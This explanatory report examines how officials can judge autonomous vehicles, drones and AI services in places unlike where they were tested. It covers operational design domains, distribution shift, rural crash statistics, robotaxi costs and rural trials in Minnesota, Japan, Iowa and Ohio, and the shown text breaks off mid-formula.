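# Deploying Autonomous Vehicles, Drones and AI Services in Places They Were Not Tested For

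## What has to be judged when an autonomous system moves to a new place

Autonomous systems are vehicles, drones and software services that act or decide without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis are the best known, but other systems deliver parcels by air or read X-rays in clinics that have no radiologist. Their makers develop and test them in a few places, mostly dense, well-mapped cities with good mobile networks, and then offer them elsewhere. Someone in each new place, perhaps a county engineer or a transport ministry official, has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use there.

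Suppose a robotaxi company wants to operate in a rural county, and the county has to judge how much of the company's safety record from a city applies there. The driverless cars have spent years in that dry, sunny city, on streets the company has mapped in fine detail, and they crash less often than the city's human drivers. In the county, half the roads are gravel, mobile coverage drops out in the valleys, and an ambulance can take forty minutes to arrive.

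The county is invented, but records like that exist. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the cities it serves. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller reduction in crashes overall. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles.

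These strong results come from very few places. Waymo had driven about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, all in five metropolitan areas, with 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Even among cities the record seems to vary. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes an exception in Austin, which is another large, warm American city. There is little reason to expect the Phoenix number in a county of gravel roads. After its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) wrote that comparisons must account for road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation.

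A good record also depends on things outside the car. Many automated vehicles find their exact position in the lane with a high-definition map, which shows details as small as signs and lane markers. Carney (2023) points out in *Automated Vehicles in Rural America* that a vehicle that relies on such maps cannot run where nobody has made one, and that roadworks or new paint make the map outdated. Bad weather or weak mobile service can also interrupt the positioning equipment. A good record also depends on staff who respond when a car is stuck, repair it, and deal with the police after a collision.

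Rescue services also have to be judged. Route Fifty's *Data shows rural disparities in traffic deaths* (2024) lists slower emergency response as one reason for the higher death rate in rural counties. In NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), the newest count from the US road safety agency, 67% of the drivers killed in rural areas died at the scene, compared with 50% in urban areas. Rural crashes also tend to happen at higher speeds, so ambulance delay cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the same collision may injure someone in Phoenix and kill someone in the county. A safety record therefore reflects the system, the place and the local support together, and the same car would quite possibly have less support in the county.

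### The basic terms

The first document to ask the company for is its operational design domain (ODD), which describes the roads, speeds, weather, times and other conditions in which it designed the system to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of this vocabulary, gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. It also describes a highway system that needs visible lane lines, which gravel roads don't have. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its digital map or follows the car ahead, and when they stay faded it asks a human to take over.

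Driver assistance is automation that steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible and must watch the road. The term here covers SAE Levels 1 and 2, though the SAE standard uses it only for Level 1. A Level 4 system does all the driving inside a defined operational design domain (ODD), without a human fallback. European rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, likewise allow only an automated driving system to let the driver disengage from the task. A good record for driver assistance partly reflects attentive drivers who caught mistakes before they became crashes, so it gives officials weak grounds for trusting similar software without a driver.

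A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue its trip must also bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Which stops are safe enough is debatable, since the end states in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a UN drafting note, range from the nearest parking spot to the middle of the lane.

Often a vehicle that is driving itself needs only remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation that a person sends over a network. In SAE's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and gives the car permission to drive over it. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows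 a remote operator to confirm a maneuver that a stationary vehicle proposes, but not to drive the vehicle. Where network coverage is patchy, a car that depends on remote assistance may have to stay stopped while it waits for help.

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Under global rules that a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026, manufacturers must do this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that the system performs at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the legal texts is not yet binding, because governments have six months from July 30, 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). For the county, the important part of the definition is "stated conditions", because a manufacturer can validate a car thoroughly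 without ever testing it on gravel.

### Distribution shift

Driving software, image readers and chatbots learn much of what they do from examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It takes three forms, which need different remedies. Here, *x* is what the sensors pick up and *y* is the correct answer, which may be a label ("tractor") or an action ("slow down and move right").

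In one form of shift, the probabilities of the various inputs, *p(x)*, change, while the right answer to any given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. For example, the correct position on a paved county road without painted lines is still the right-hand side, but a model that learned to find it from the lines can no longer use them. Carney writes that automated vehicles have traditionally struggled on gravel, dirt and other roads without clear markings, but that newer technology depends less on markings. Developers can often catch this kind of shift early, because software can flag images unlike any in its training data.

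The mix can also change. Each thing looks much as it does anywhere, but some things turn up far more often, so that *p(y)* changes while *p(x|y)* does not. Carney's rural traffic runs from horse-drawn buggies to combine harvesters and 18-wheel trucks, each at its own speed, and the list of rural hazards in the University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*, a federally funded trial, includes animals on the road. A rough formula shows why this matters:

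failures per mile = *r*₁*f*₁ + *r*₂*f*₂ + *r*₃*f*₃ + …

Here *r* is how often the vehicle meets one kind of situation per mile, and *f* is the chance that it handles that situation badly. Suppose it mishandles one in every 1,000 slow farm vehicles it meets. In a city where it meets one every 100,000 miles, it would fail once in 100 million miles, and a test fleet would probably never encounter the failure. In a farming county where it meets one every 20 miles, the same software would fail once every 20,000 miles.

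The formula also suggests a remedy. The *r* values depend on the place, and the county can estimate them by counting its own tractors and cattle. If the *f* values are the same as in the city, the county can then apply the formula. But the *f* values may differ, because a tractor that the car meets in dust, or just over the crest of a hill, is harder to handle than one on a wide, clear avenue.

The change that is hardest to handle is one in the right response to the same input, *p(y|x)*. On a narrow gravel road, drivers commonly keep to the middle, where the surface is firmest, and give way when someone comes towards them. An oncoming car in the middle of the road is an emergency in a city but ordinary on gravel, where the right response is to ease over and let it pass. A vehicle that brakes hard on the loose surface, or keeps to the soft edge the whole way, is applying city rules where they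 are wrong. More city data will not help, and neither will a check for unfamiliar images, because the approaching car may look perfectly familiar. Someone who knows how people drive there has to supply the right response.

A real gravel road can bring all of these changes at once, and a written ODD does not necessarily exclude them. For example, "two-lane roads, up to 55 mph, dry, daylight" describes both a suburban road in Arizona and many of the county's roads.

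### Rural roads in figures

These differences matter on a large part of the road network. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Federal-Aid Highway Lane-Length* (2025) classifies 68% of American lane-miles as rural, with shares ranging from 15% in New Jersey to 96% in North Dakota. Three quarters of the rural lane-miles are on local roads and minor collectors outside the federal-aid system, where the agency estimates lane length by assuming that roads have two lanes.

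| United States, 2024 | Rural | Urban | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 21% | 79% | NHTSA |
| Share of lane-miles | 68% | 32% | FHWA |
| Share of miles driven | 31% | 69% | NHTSA |
| Share of road deaths | 41% | 58% | NHTSA |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.56 | 1.01 | NHTSA |
| Deaths in which a vehicle left its lane or the road | 63% | 36% | NHTSA |
| Deaths in the dark on unlit roads | 36% | 20% | NHTSA |

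The 41% is 16,006 of the 39,254 people killed on American roads in 2024. If rural roads had been as safe per mile as urban ones, about 5,600 fewer people would have died.

A county that wants a local baseline, meaning the rate of harm from people or existing services in the same place and conditions, should check what the available figures count. NHTSA classifies deaths by whether the stretch of road where the crash happened is rural or urban, and it counted 17,375 rural deaths in 2022. Route Fifty's article, which counts deaths in nonmetropolitan counties, gives roughly 10,000 for the same year. Baselines also go out of date. Between 2015 and 2024 the rural death rate per mile fell by 19% while the urban rate rose by 25%, so the rural rate dropped from 2.4 times the urban rate to 1.5 times. These figures all come from the United States, and a ministry in a poorer country cannot assume the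 same proportions, so it has to find or build its own count.

### The two errors

The county can go wrong by releasing a system that is unsafe there or by withholding one that would save lives. Either mistake comes from misjudging how the system compares with local drivers. EU law uses a similar comparison, defining an "unreasonable risk" as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A robotaxi might crash more often in the county than in Phoenix and still be safer than the county's drivers, or it might drive exactly as it did in Phoenix and be less safe than they are.

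There are serious reasons to fear the second error. Alcohol-impaired driving is involved in 30% of rural traffic deaths and speeding in 28%, about the same as in cities, and alcohol does not impair software. Carney cites census figures showing that about 2.5 million people in mainly rural counties live in households without a vehicle, and many of them have no bus service. Crash statistics don't record the harm this does them, such as missed hospital appointments. Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every 8 days when it was driving over 4 million miles a week.

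But that estimate comes from city streets, and the rural table gives reasons to doubt that it fully applies to rural roads. Most rural deaths involve a vehicle leaving its lane or the road, and many happen in the dark on unlit roads. An automated driver might prevent many of these crashes because it does not fall asleep. It might also cause some if it cannot tell where the gravel ends and the ditch begins. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurements beyond the city data.

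The decision also depends on how many vehicles it covers. Waymo's estimate implies one serious crash prevented in about 4.6 million miles. Ten robotaxis driving 50,000 miles a year each would need some nine years to prevent one, even if the city benefit held in full. A county that delays such a fleet for a winter of tests therefore adds very little to its expected number of serious crashes, though its residents without cars also have to wait. Delay matters more across a whole country. Americans drive about a trillion rural miles a year, and years of delay across all of them could mean thousands more deaths if the benefit is real. But early release multiplies the effect of any flaw, because every car in a fleet shares the same software. With the farm-vehicle flaw above, those ten cars would mishandle 25 encounters a year.

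Officials feel a bad release more than a bad refusal, because a crash has an identifiable victim and probably video footage, whereas nobody can identify the person a refused system would have saved. That gives officials a motive to refuse, but it isn't evidence that the system is unsafe. They can also choose something between full approval and refusal. The county could admit the cars on paved roads in daylight, or with a safety driver aboard, and gather evidence on the gravel before going further.

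The steps below are in roughly the order the county would need them: find out which systems are available, compare local conditions with the ODD, measure how far performance falls, adapt the system, and check what happens when the network or the power fails. Drones and AI services need the same checks with different details. The remaining steps are to weigh the local evidence and decide whether to approve the system. A small country may have to make that decision about a system that another country has already certified.

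## Where autonomous systems run, and why sparse places get them late or in another form

In late 2026, driverless services run thousands of vehicles, nearly all of them in large cities. Cost is much of the reason. Automation in sparse places usually comes with a human operator aboard, runs at very low speed, or is built into a car that someone has to buy and supervise.

### Robotaxis and driverless trucks in late 2026

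By September 2026, Waymo was giving the public driverless rides in 14 American cities (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). The company does not disclose its exact fleet sizes, but Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reproduces a breakdown by Bloomberg.

| Waymo, September 1, 2026 | Robotaxis | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
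| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Eight other cities | from a few dozen to 100 or so each | 50 to 60 or so each |

These areas add up to about 1,590 square miles. In late October Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 more, bringing the total to roughly 1,840, or 0.05% of the country's land. A reliable count of the people living inside the zones is hard to find, but if they average 5,000 people per square mile, which is only a guess, they hold about 9 million people, or less than 3% of Americans. The zones' share of the country's roads is even harder to estimate, because a square mile of city contains far more road than a square mile of farmland.

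None of the territory Waymo added in October was rural. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that all of it extended cities where the cars already ran with nobody in the driver's seat. The Los Angeles zone, for example, grew down the coast to Torrance, and the Nashville zone grew south to the zoo. The 30 American places on Waymo's map of current and future locations are all large metropolitan areas, and its plans abroad are for London, Tokyo, Munich and Singapore. Even in the cities Waymo serves, the cars pick up and drop off passengers only in certain areas, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

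Legal permission can come well before service, so a county shouldn't assume that a permit will bring autonomous cars. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, and the company's next filing listed 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) treats the larger area mostly as a statement of intent, because the public data don't include the number of trips in each tract.

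The Chinese operators Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also built their services in large cities such as Wuhan, Beijing and Guangzhou, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai were among their early markets abroad.

Driverless trucks do cross rural land. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody at the wheel, although it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. But an interstate has wide marked lanes and no oncoming traffic, which makes it very different from the county's gravel roads, and freight trucks don't take residents to the clinic.

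### What a trip costs where few people travel

A robotaxi operator spends a lot before it carries its first passenger. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that before the planned launch, Waymo has to map city streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it spent months checking how the software performed on local streets and working with the emergency services. Service also opens gradually. In Houston, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone else in August.

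An invented example shows why this favours cities. Suppose an operator pays $10 million a year to map, staff and equip an area of 300 km², however many people ride. Each trip then has to carry a share of that sum:

fixed cost per trip = *F* / (365 × *A* × *d*)

Here *F* is the yearly cost, *A* is the area in km² and *d* is the number of trips per km² each day. At 50 trips per km², the area produces 15,000 trips a day, or about 5.5 million a year, so the yearly cost works out to $1.83 per trip. At 0.5 trips per km², it produces 150 trips a day, or about 55,000 a year, and the cost rises to about $183 per trip. Energy, cleaning and wear are extra.

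The busy case is close to real figures. The state regulator counted 1,528,823 rides in Waymo's cars in California in September 2026, and Waymo's zones there covered about 500 square miles at the start of that month. That is roughly 39 rides per km² a day.

The sparse case overstates the fixed cost, because a company expecting 150 trips a day would buy fewer cars and hire fewer people than one expecting 15,000. If it cut its yearly fixed costs to $2 million, they would come to about $37 a trip, still twenty times the city figure. Some costs won't shrink much further, because somebody has to be on duty whenever the cars are running, and a recovery truck has to be within reach even if the fleet needs it once a month.

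Distance also raises running costs. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard points out that the need for remote assistance grows with miles driven, whether or not anyone is in the car. The cars stopped for assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, or about 4 times per 100 rides. At that rate, a 10-mile rural trip that required driving another 10 miles to reach the passenger would need help about once in every ten rides, and probably more often where there are gravel roads and cattle.

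Even the dense service may not be profitable yet. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and other ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet does not report Waymo's share separately, and some of the loss presumably comes from spending on growth. A company that may be losing money has good reason to open next where riders are concentrated. Electrek reports that Waymo's goal was a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In the example, the dense area would supply 105,000 of those rides and the sparse area 1,050.

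### A van with an operator in Minnesota

Public money sometimes pays for self-driving services where fares can't cover the cost. Grand Rapids, Minnesota, is a city of about 11,000 people that gets around 60 inches of snow a year. Since 2022 it has had goMARTI, a free service of self-driving minivans that residents book by app or telephone. KFF Health News' *People With Disabilities Hope Autonomous Vehicles Deliver Independence* reports that the service has five vans, equipped by the Michigan company May Mobility, and more than $13 million in funding until spring 2027.

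The state's transport department led the project, and its final report (MnDOT, 2025) covers the first 27 months. The vans carried 18,698 riders over about 225,000 miles. By the end they served 74 stops along about 23 miles of road, counting each direction separately. Ridership doubled from 5,685 in 2023 to 11,566 in 2024, a real success for a town that size, and 57% of riders used the service weekly. Demand was still low by a robotaxi company's standards. In 2024 each van carried about seven riders per day of service, while Waymo's cars in California each gave about 24 rides a day.

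The automated share of the driving rose steeply at first and then levelled off:

| Month | Share of driving automated | Snow days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 30.5% | 15 |
| July 2023 | 84.3% | 0 |
| February 2024 | 92.6% | 6 |
| July 2024 | 89.7% | 0 |
| December 2024 | 87.4% | 9 |

At first, the vans braked hard for snowbanks and even for falling snow, until May Mobility improved the software. The operators also learned to favour the main roads, which the city ploughs first. But the vans did slightly worse in a snowless July 2024 than they had in February, so snow can't account for most of the remaining tenth. Some of it may be the operators' caution. On the ride that KFF Health News describes, the operator took over at every roundabout and to pass a cyclist, saying it was "better safe than sorry".

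An operator sits in the driver's seat on every trip, for several reasons. A human has to drive below 0°F because the laser sensors are outside their working range. The operator can also take over in a snowstorm or after a technical fault, which keeps the service running on days when a driverless fleet would have to stop. About one rider in ten uses a wheelchair, and according to MnDOT, no current automated vehicle can load and secure a wheelchair without human help. Removing the operator would therefore shut out some of the people the project most wanted to reach.

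MnDOT lists only two collisions, both minor, in which someone else ran into the back of a van. This is encouraging, but the vans drove a small distance and always had an operator ready to step in.

The cost per rider can only be estimated roughly. If the $13 million covers the whole period from 2022, the service costs about $290 per rider if ridership stays at its 2024 level, or closer to $180 if ridership doubles again after 2024. The budget presumably also pays for research and publicity, so an established service might cost less.

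Removing the operator would not change the total cost per ride much. The vans carried 1.3 riders per hour of service, so at an assumed $30 an hour, the operator's time accounts for about $23 of each ride. The rest pays for vehicles, engineering and support. For instance, the project relied on a local call center that had answered 3,306 calls about goMARTI after two years, and those calls led to 1,524 completed rides. Even perfect driving software would not replace the call center for riders who can't or won't use the app.

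The vans run between fixed stops in the middle of a small town. Frank Douma, a University of Minnesota researcher who has studied the project, told KFF Health News that such services will probably need set routes and regular stops for the foreseeable future, and that on-demand trips to unfamiliar addresses in the countryside would be more complicated. Serving the county's outlying farms would require such trips.

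### Slow vehicles and monitored buses in Japan

Japan has a more pressing reason to automate its local transport. Jiji Press' *Japanese Firms Tap Self-Driving to Ease Local Transport Woes* (2026) cites economy ministry figures showing a shortage of 21,000 bus drivers in 2024, which the ministry expects to reach 36,000 by 2030. When the last driver on a village route retires, the village may be left with no bus. An automated bus is then much easier to justify than it would be in a town where the county could hire someone to drive an ordinary van.

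Japan's national government aimed to have driverless passenger services in about 50 places by fiscal 2025 and in more than 100 by fiscal 2027. The first service to reach Level 4 did so in 2023 in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture. Its vehicles resemble golf carts and travel at up to 12 km/h along about 2 km of a former railway line. These conditions make the driving much easier to automate, since a cart at that speed can stop within a few metres and the path keeps it away from ordinary traffic. The approach suits places with a spare strip of land and passengers who are in no hurry, but it offers little to a county where the hospital is 30 miles away.

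Larger vehicles on ordinary roads are at an earlier stage. Toyota's e-Palette, a small electric bus for 17 people including the driver, has Level 2 driver assistance, and Toyota aims to raise it to Level 4 in fiscal 2027. A partnership led by NTT Docomo Business, a telecommunications company, aims to reach Level 4 on parts of some public roads in the same year. In January 2026 it tested a Level 2 bus for four days at a zoo in Yokohama, and about 200 people took trial rides. The partners still have to work out how to drive around parked vehicles and on roads with poor visibility. Yokohama is one of Japan's biggest cities, and the test depended on a fast 5G network, so a good result there would be weak evidence that the bus could work in a mountain village.

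Japanese law has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads since April 2023, but the operator must monitor them remotely, have a system for responding to accidents and protect them against cyberattack. Meeting these requirements costs about the same however few passengers a bus carries. Jiji Press lists the expense of vehicles and monitoring equipment among the main obstacles to deployment.

### Automation that arrives in private cars

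Most rural residents will probably first use automation as driver assistance in their own car. It needs no depot, local staff or county approval, because the maker sells the same car everywhere. But it doesn't help people who can't drive, such as teenagers who are too young or people who have lost their sight, and features that rely on painted lines are little help on gravel roads.

Drone delivery is a partial exception to this pattern because it often began in rural areas, where roads are slow and there are fewer people to fly over.

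### Does the gap close as costs fall?

Waymo announced in May 2026 that it would soon cover just over 1,400 square miles, and by late October it covered about 1,840. This early rate is a poor guide to later growth, because operators open the busiest areas first and each later square mile tends to hold fewer riders than the one before. If coverage kept growing by the same percentage, it would take in the entire United States in about a dozen years.

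Cheaper technology is a better argument. Several developers, including Wayve, are working on cars that drive without detailed maps. Suppose mapping accounts for $3 million of the $10 million in the invented example. Without it, the fixed cost in the sparse area falls from $183 to $128 a trip, still far above the dense area's $1.83. Even a 90% cut in the total fixed cost would leave $18 a trip, and matching the dense area would take a 99% cut.

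Privately owned driverless cars would change the costs much more. The owner would pay for the car, park it and clean it, and the maker would spread the cost of the software over every car it sold. If a maker spent $500 million on the software and sold a million cars, that would be $500 a car for a farmer or a Phoenix commuter. The density of trips would have almost no effect on the cost. This is the strongest reason to expect the gap to narrow without anyone planning for it.

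Yet the maker would still have to support those cars. When one stops on a hill with no signal, somebody has to take responsibility for it, and sending help to a single car in a remote area is expensive. The maker can avoid that expense by limiting the operational design domain to highways and well-marked roads. The farmer would then own a car that drives itself to the city but stops or returns control to the farmer at the last turn before home. Rural households without a vehicle would also benefit least from private cars, unless a county or a neighbour bought one to share.

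Falling costs will probably bring driverless travel to rural car owners on good roads well before they bring a shared service to people who can't drive. A shared service in a sparse place will need a subsidy, as rural buses usually do. A county considering one should compare an automated van with a dial-a-ride van and a paid driver, if it can find one, and get a price for both. If the automated van costs more, the county is partly paying for an experiment, and it should decide beforehand what it wants to learn and who will pay when any grant runs out.

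## Comparing local roads with the conditions the system was proved in

A company that wants to serve the county will provide its operational design domain (ODD), but it may have driven a million miles in some of the listed conditions and ten in others. The county should ask how many miles the company has driven in each condition and treat only those with high mileage as proved. It can then describe its own roads in the same terms and look for differences.

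### How to make the comparison

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, gives the company and the county a shared vocabulary. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as surfaces and junctions), environment (including weather, dust and positioning signals) and dynamic elements (mainly other road users). The full scheme is long, but nine attributes are enough for a first comparison: surface, markings, signs, speed, junction type, road users, animals, weather and positioning signal.

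The county then records the same nine conditions for its own roads, using measurements where it can get them. Posted speed limits are a poor substitute for measured speeds. Traffic often exceeded the limit on the rural parts of three routes used in a state-led trial in Ohio, according to the Ohio Rural ADS Project's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024). Much of the other information is easy to collect. The road department knows which roads are gravel, snowplough drivers know which hills stay icy, and a few weeks of dashboard video will show how often a driver meets a tractor.

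Next, the county weights each mismatch by the distance the new service would drive in it, preferably using a list of the trips the service would make. Road length is a bad weight because half the county's roads are gravel but few people use each one. Existing traffic is also a bad weight if the service is meant for people on outlying farms, whose trips start on gravel far more often than the average car's. The county should also count how many of the service's trips include each mismatch, since a car has to get through every part of a trip to finish it.

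A mismatch shows where evidence is missing, but does not necessarily mean the system is unsafe. How much it matters depends on whether the system relies on what differs. Missing lane lines are a serious problem for a car that steers by them and almost irrelevant to one that steers by satellite positioning and a detailed map, though the second car is worse off if its positioning fails.

Finally, the county looks for conditions that the company has tested separately but never together. If each of the nine attributes is either like the proving ground or unlike it, there are 512 combinations, which is too many to test. There are only 36 pairs of attributes, so pairs are a sensible place to start. After that, the best step is probably to ask local drivers where they slow down and why.

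### A trip to the clinic

Suppose the service would mostly take people from farms to a clinic 20 miles away. The trip has 2 miles of gravel, 3 miles of paved road without markings, 14 miles of marked two-lane highway and a mile in town. All the figures here are invented.

| Attribute | Proved by the company | On the clinic trip | Miles outside | Trips affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Paved | 2 miles of gravel | 10% | All |
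| Markings | Painted lanes | None on 5 miles, including the gravel | 25% | All |
| Signs | Posted speed limits | No posted limit on the gravel | 10% | All |
| Speed | Up to 65 mph | Up to 60 mph | 0% | None |
| Junctions | Traffic lights, and stop signs on slow streets | Left turn from a stop sign onto the highway | Under 1% | Half |
| Road users | Cars, trucks, cyclists | A slow tractor every 20 miles | Under 1% | Most |
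| Animals | Dogs | Deer or cattle every 200 miles | Under 1% | One in ten |
| Weather | Dry or wet roads | Snow or ice on 40 days a year | 11% | 11% |
| Positioning | Corrected satellite signal throughout | No correction on 3 miles | 15% | All |

Adding up the percentages would count the gravel three times. If one of the 3 miles without a corrected signal is gravel and the other two are highway, then on a day without snow 7 of the 20 miles are outside the proved conditions, which leaves 65% inside, not counting the brief encounters. Snow and ice lower the share inside to 58% over the year. But no complete trip stays within the proved conditions, because every trip starts or ends on gravel.

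The company could offer to skip the gravel and pick people up where the pavement begins. That would remove only a tenth of the miles, but a rider who can't drive would need another way to cover the first 2 miles.

Some of these conditions also occur together. The mile with both gravel and no corrected signal is 5% of the trip and has snow or ice 11% of the time, so all three coincide on about 0.55% of the miles driven. A fleet of ten cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover about 2,700 miles a year in those conditions. The real figure is probably higher, because ploughs usually reach gravel roads last. The percentages also don't measure severity, and a county might reasonably worry more about one left turn across fast traffic than about 3 miles of quiet, unpainted pavement.

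### Eighty drives in Iowa

The University of Iowa collected evidence on many of these attributes in ADS for Rural America, a $7 million trial. From 2021 to 2023, its team made 80 drives on a 47-mile loop from Iowa City through the small towns of Hills, Riverside and Kalona. The route included divided highway, two-lane highway, unmarked pavement and gravel. The vehicle was a Ford Transit shuttle running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It found its position with a corrected satellite signal, followed a high-definition map and detected obstacles mainly by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout.

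The team automated more of the loop in each phase:

| Phase | New task | Automated share of each full drive | Left turns onto Highway 22 completed under automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2021 | Divided highway | 37–63% | Driven by hand |
| Feb–Mar 2022 | Two-lane highways, ramps | 27–75% | 2 of 18 |
| Jun–Jul 2022 | Towns, traffic lights | 89–95% | 3 of 13 |
| Oct 2022 | Unmarked and gravel roads | 96–99% | 4 of 10 |
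| Jan 2023 | Alerts about stopped vehicles | 94–99.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Apr–May 2023 | Parking | 96–100% | 10 of 20 |

The automated share rose mostly because the team switched the automation on for more kinds of road. Reliability improved much less. A disengagement occurs when the automation goes off and a human takes over. *Phase 1 (Controlled-Access Divided Highway/Interstate) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) counts 137 disengagements that safety drivers chose to make in the first phase, or one every 2.4 automated miles. There were 171 in the winter phase, 283 in the town phase and 180 in the gravel phase. Carney's *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* counts 259 in the last phase, or one every 3.7 automated miles. Many of these were precautions or planned handovers, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have ended in a crash. Still, although the shuttle could drive 98%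 of a route by itself, it needed a person every few miles and was a long way from running without one.

The causes of disengagements changed more than the rate did. In the first phase, the most common cause was a lower speed limit that the system did not recognize, usually at the edge of a town, which led to 31 disengagements. The team corrected the map, and the number fell to 15 in the next phase. By the last phase, the most common cause was turning in front of approaching vehicles, with 52 disengagements. Lane changes came next, with safety drivers having to step in for 32 of the 80 on the route. Another 27 disengagements involved vehicles parked in the shuttle's lane. The shuttle could edge past them but could not leave its lane to avoid them. A team can correct a speed limit in a map fairly quickly, but this team had not solved the problem of fast cross traffic after eighteen months of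 work.

The team also had to change the map for the gravel road. The original map routed the shuttle along the far right, so the team moved the centre of its lane about 18 inches towards the middle of the road, where local people drive. Carney (2024) writes in *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* that the shuttle then drove 99% of the gravel miles under automation.

That is a good result for following an empty gravel road, but the shuttle met only two oncoming vehicles there in ten drives. It passed a large truck on a straight stretch, but the safety driver took over when it met a pickup on a hill with a double bend and glare. The lidar did not detect oncoming vehicles early enough to give the shuttle much time to make room for them, as local drivers do. Two meetings are far too few to show whether a vehicle can follow this custom.

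Wet gravel seems to have been harder for the shuttle. KIWA Radio's *UI research finds automated vehicles not yet ready for rural roads* reports that the shuttle had trouble determining when to move to the middle of the road, especially in wet weather.

Unmarked pavement was easier than the team expected because the shuttle never used painted lines. In the gravel phase, it also drove 99% of those miles under automation. The only disengagement happened when the shuttle and a farm tractor with a wide load reached a narrow bridge at the same time. Testing the shuttle separately with tractors on open road and on empty bridges would have missed this problem.

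The shuttle depended on its positioning signal instead. During one night drive in the last phase, the satellite correction degraded and the shuttle drifted right onto the rumble strips, a warning that a gravel road does not provide. The safety driver steered back twice, then drove by hand until the signal recovered.

Carney (2024), in *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report*, describes a winter drive in freezing rain during which ice built up on the lidar and left a wedge of missing data straight ahead. The software treated the missing data as an empty road, and the vehicle carried on. It still detected roadside signs, but the safety driver and co-pilot saw oncoming vehicles that never appeared on its display. This fault is more worrying than one that makes a vehicle slow down when it cannot see, which is only inconvenient. The team then checked the sensors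 at every stop in icy weather. That works with two trained people aboard, but a driverless vehicle would have to detect the ice itself.

### Three vans in Ohio

The Ohio trial used much the same technology. Its team first drove a Ford Fusion equipped with Autoware, another open-source program, for 1,233.5 miles near Marysville, mostly by hand. It then used Apollo in two Transit vans and a Chrysler Pacifica, which covered 3,822 miles on three rural and small-town routes near Athens. The automation drove 68.3% of those miles, and the vans had no safety incidents on the routes.

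Ohio's lower percentage is hard to compare with Iowa's because the Iowa team drove the same loop for more than a year and corrected the map as it went, while the Ohio team divided its time among three routes. Ohio's figure may be closer to what a newcomer would achieve in the county during its first months.

The Ohio Rural ADS Project describes disengagements as frequent, especially around other traffic and pedestrians in small towns. The Apollo software also had trouble starting and sometimes switched on and off within a short distance. Crews recorded a reason for each disengagement, and students at Youngstown State University logged the road features present each time. But TRC, the test centre that helped run the vans, says in its *Rural ADS Project Update* that the project drew no conclusions about cause and effect. Bends may appear often in the log because they are hard to drive, or just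 because the routes have a lot of them.

The Ohio team also found discrepancies in the speed limits mapped for one of the three routes, and recommended that mapping take better account of varied road conditions and limits. Even where the mapped limit was correct, the software could take bends so fast that the crew felt the van was about to leave the road, although it stayed in its lane. The mapping company then supplied maps with lower speeds in some places.

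Track tests before the road trial produced the most useful numbers for a county. The vans detected ordinary cars and adult pedestrians at about 50 m, but truck trailers and child-sized pedestrians at only about 25 m. They could not avoid a stopped obstacle at speeds above 35 mph.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same limit:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

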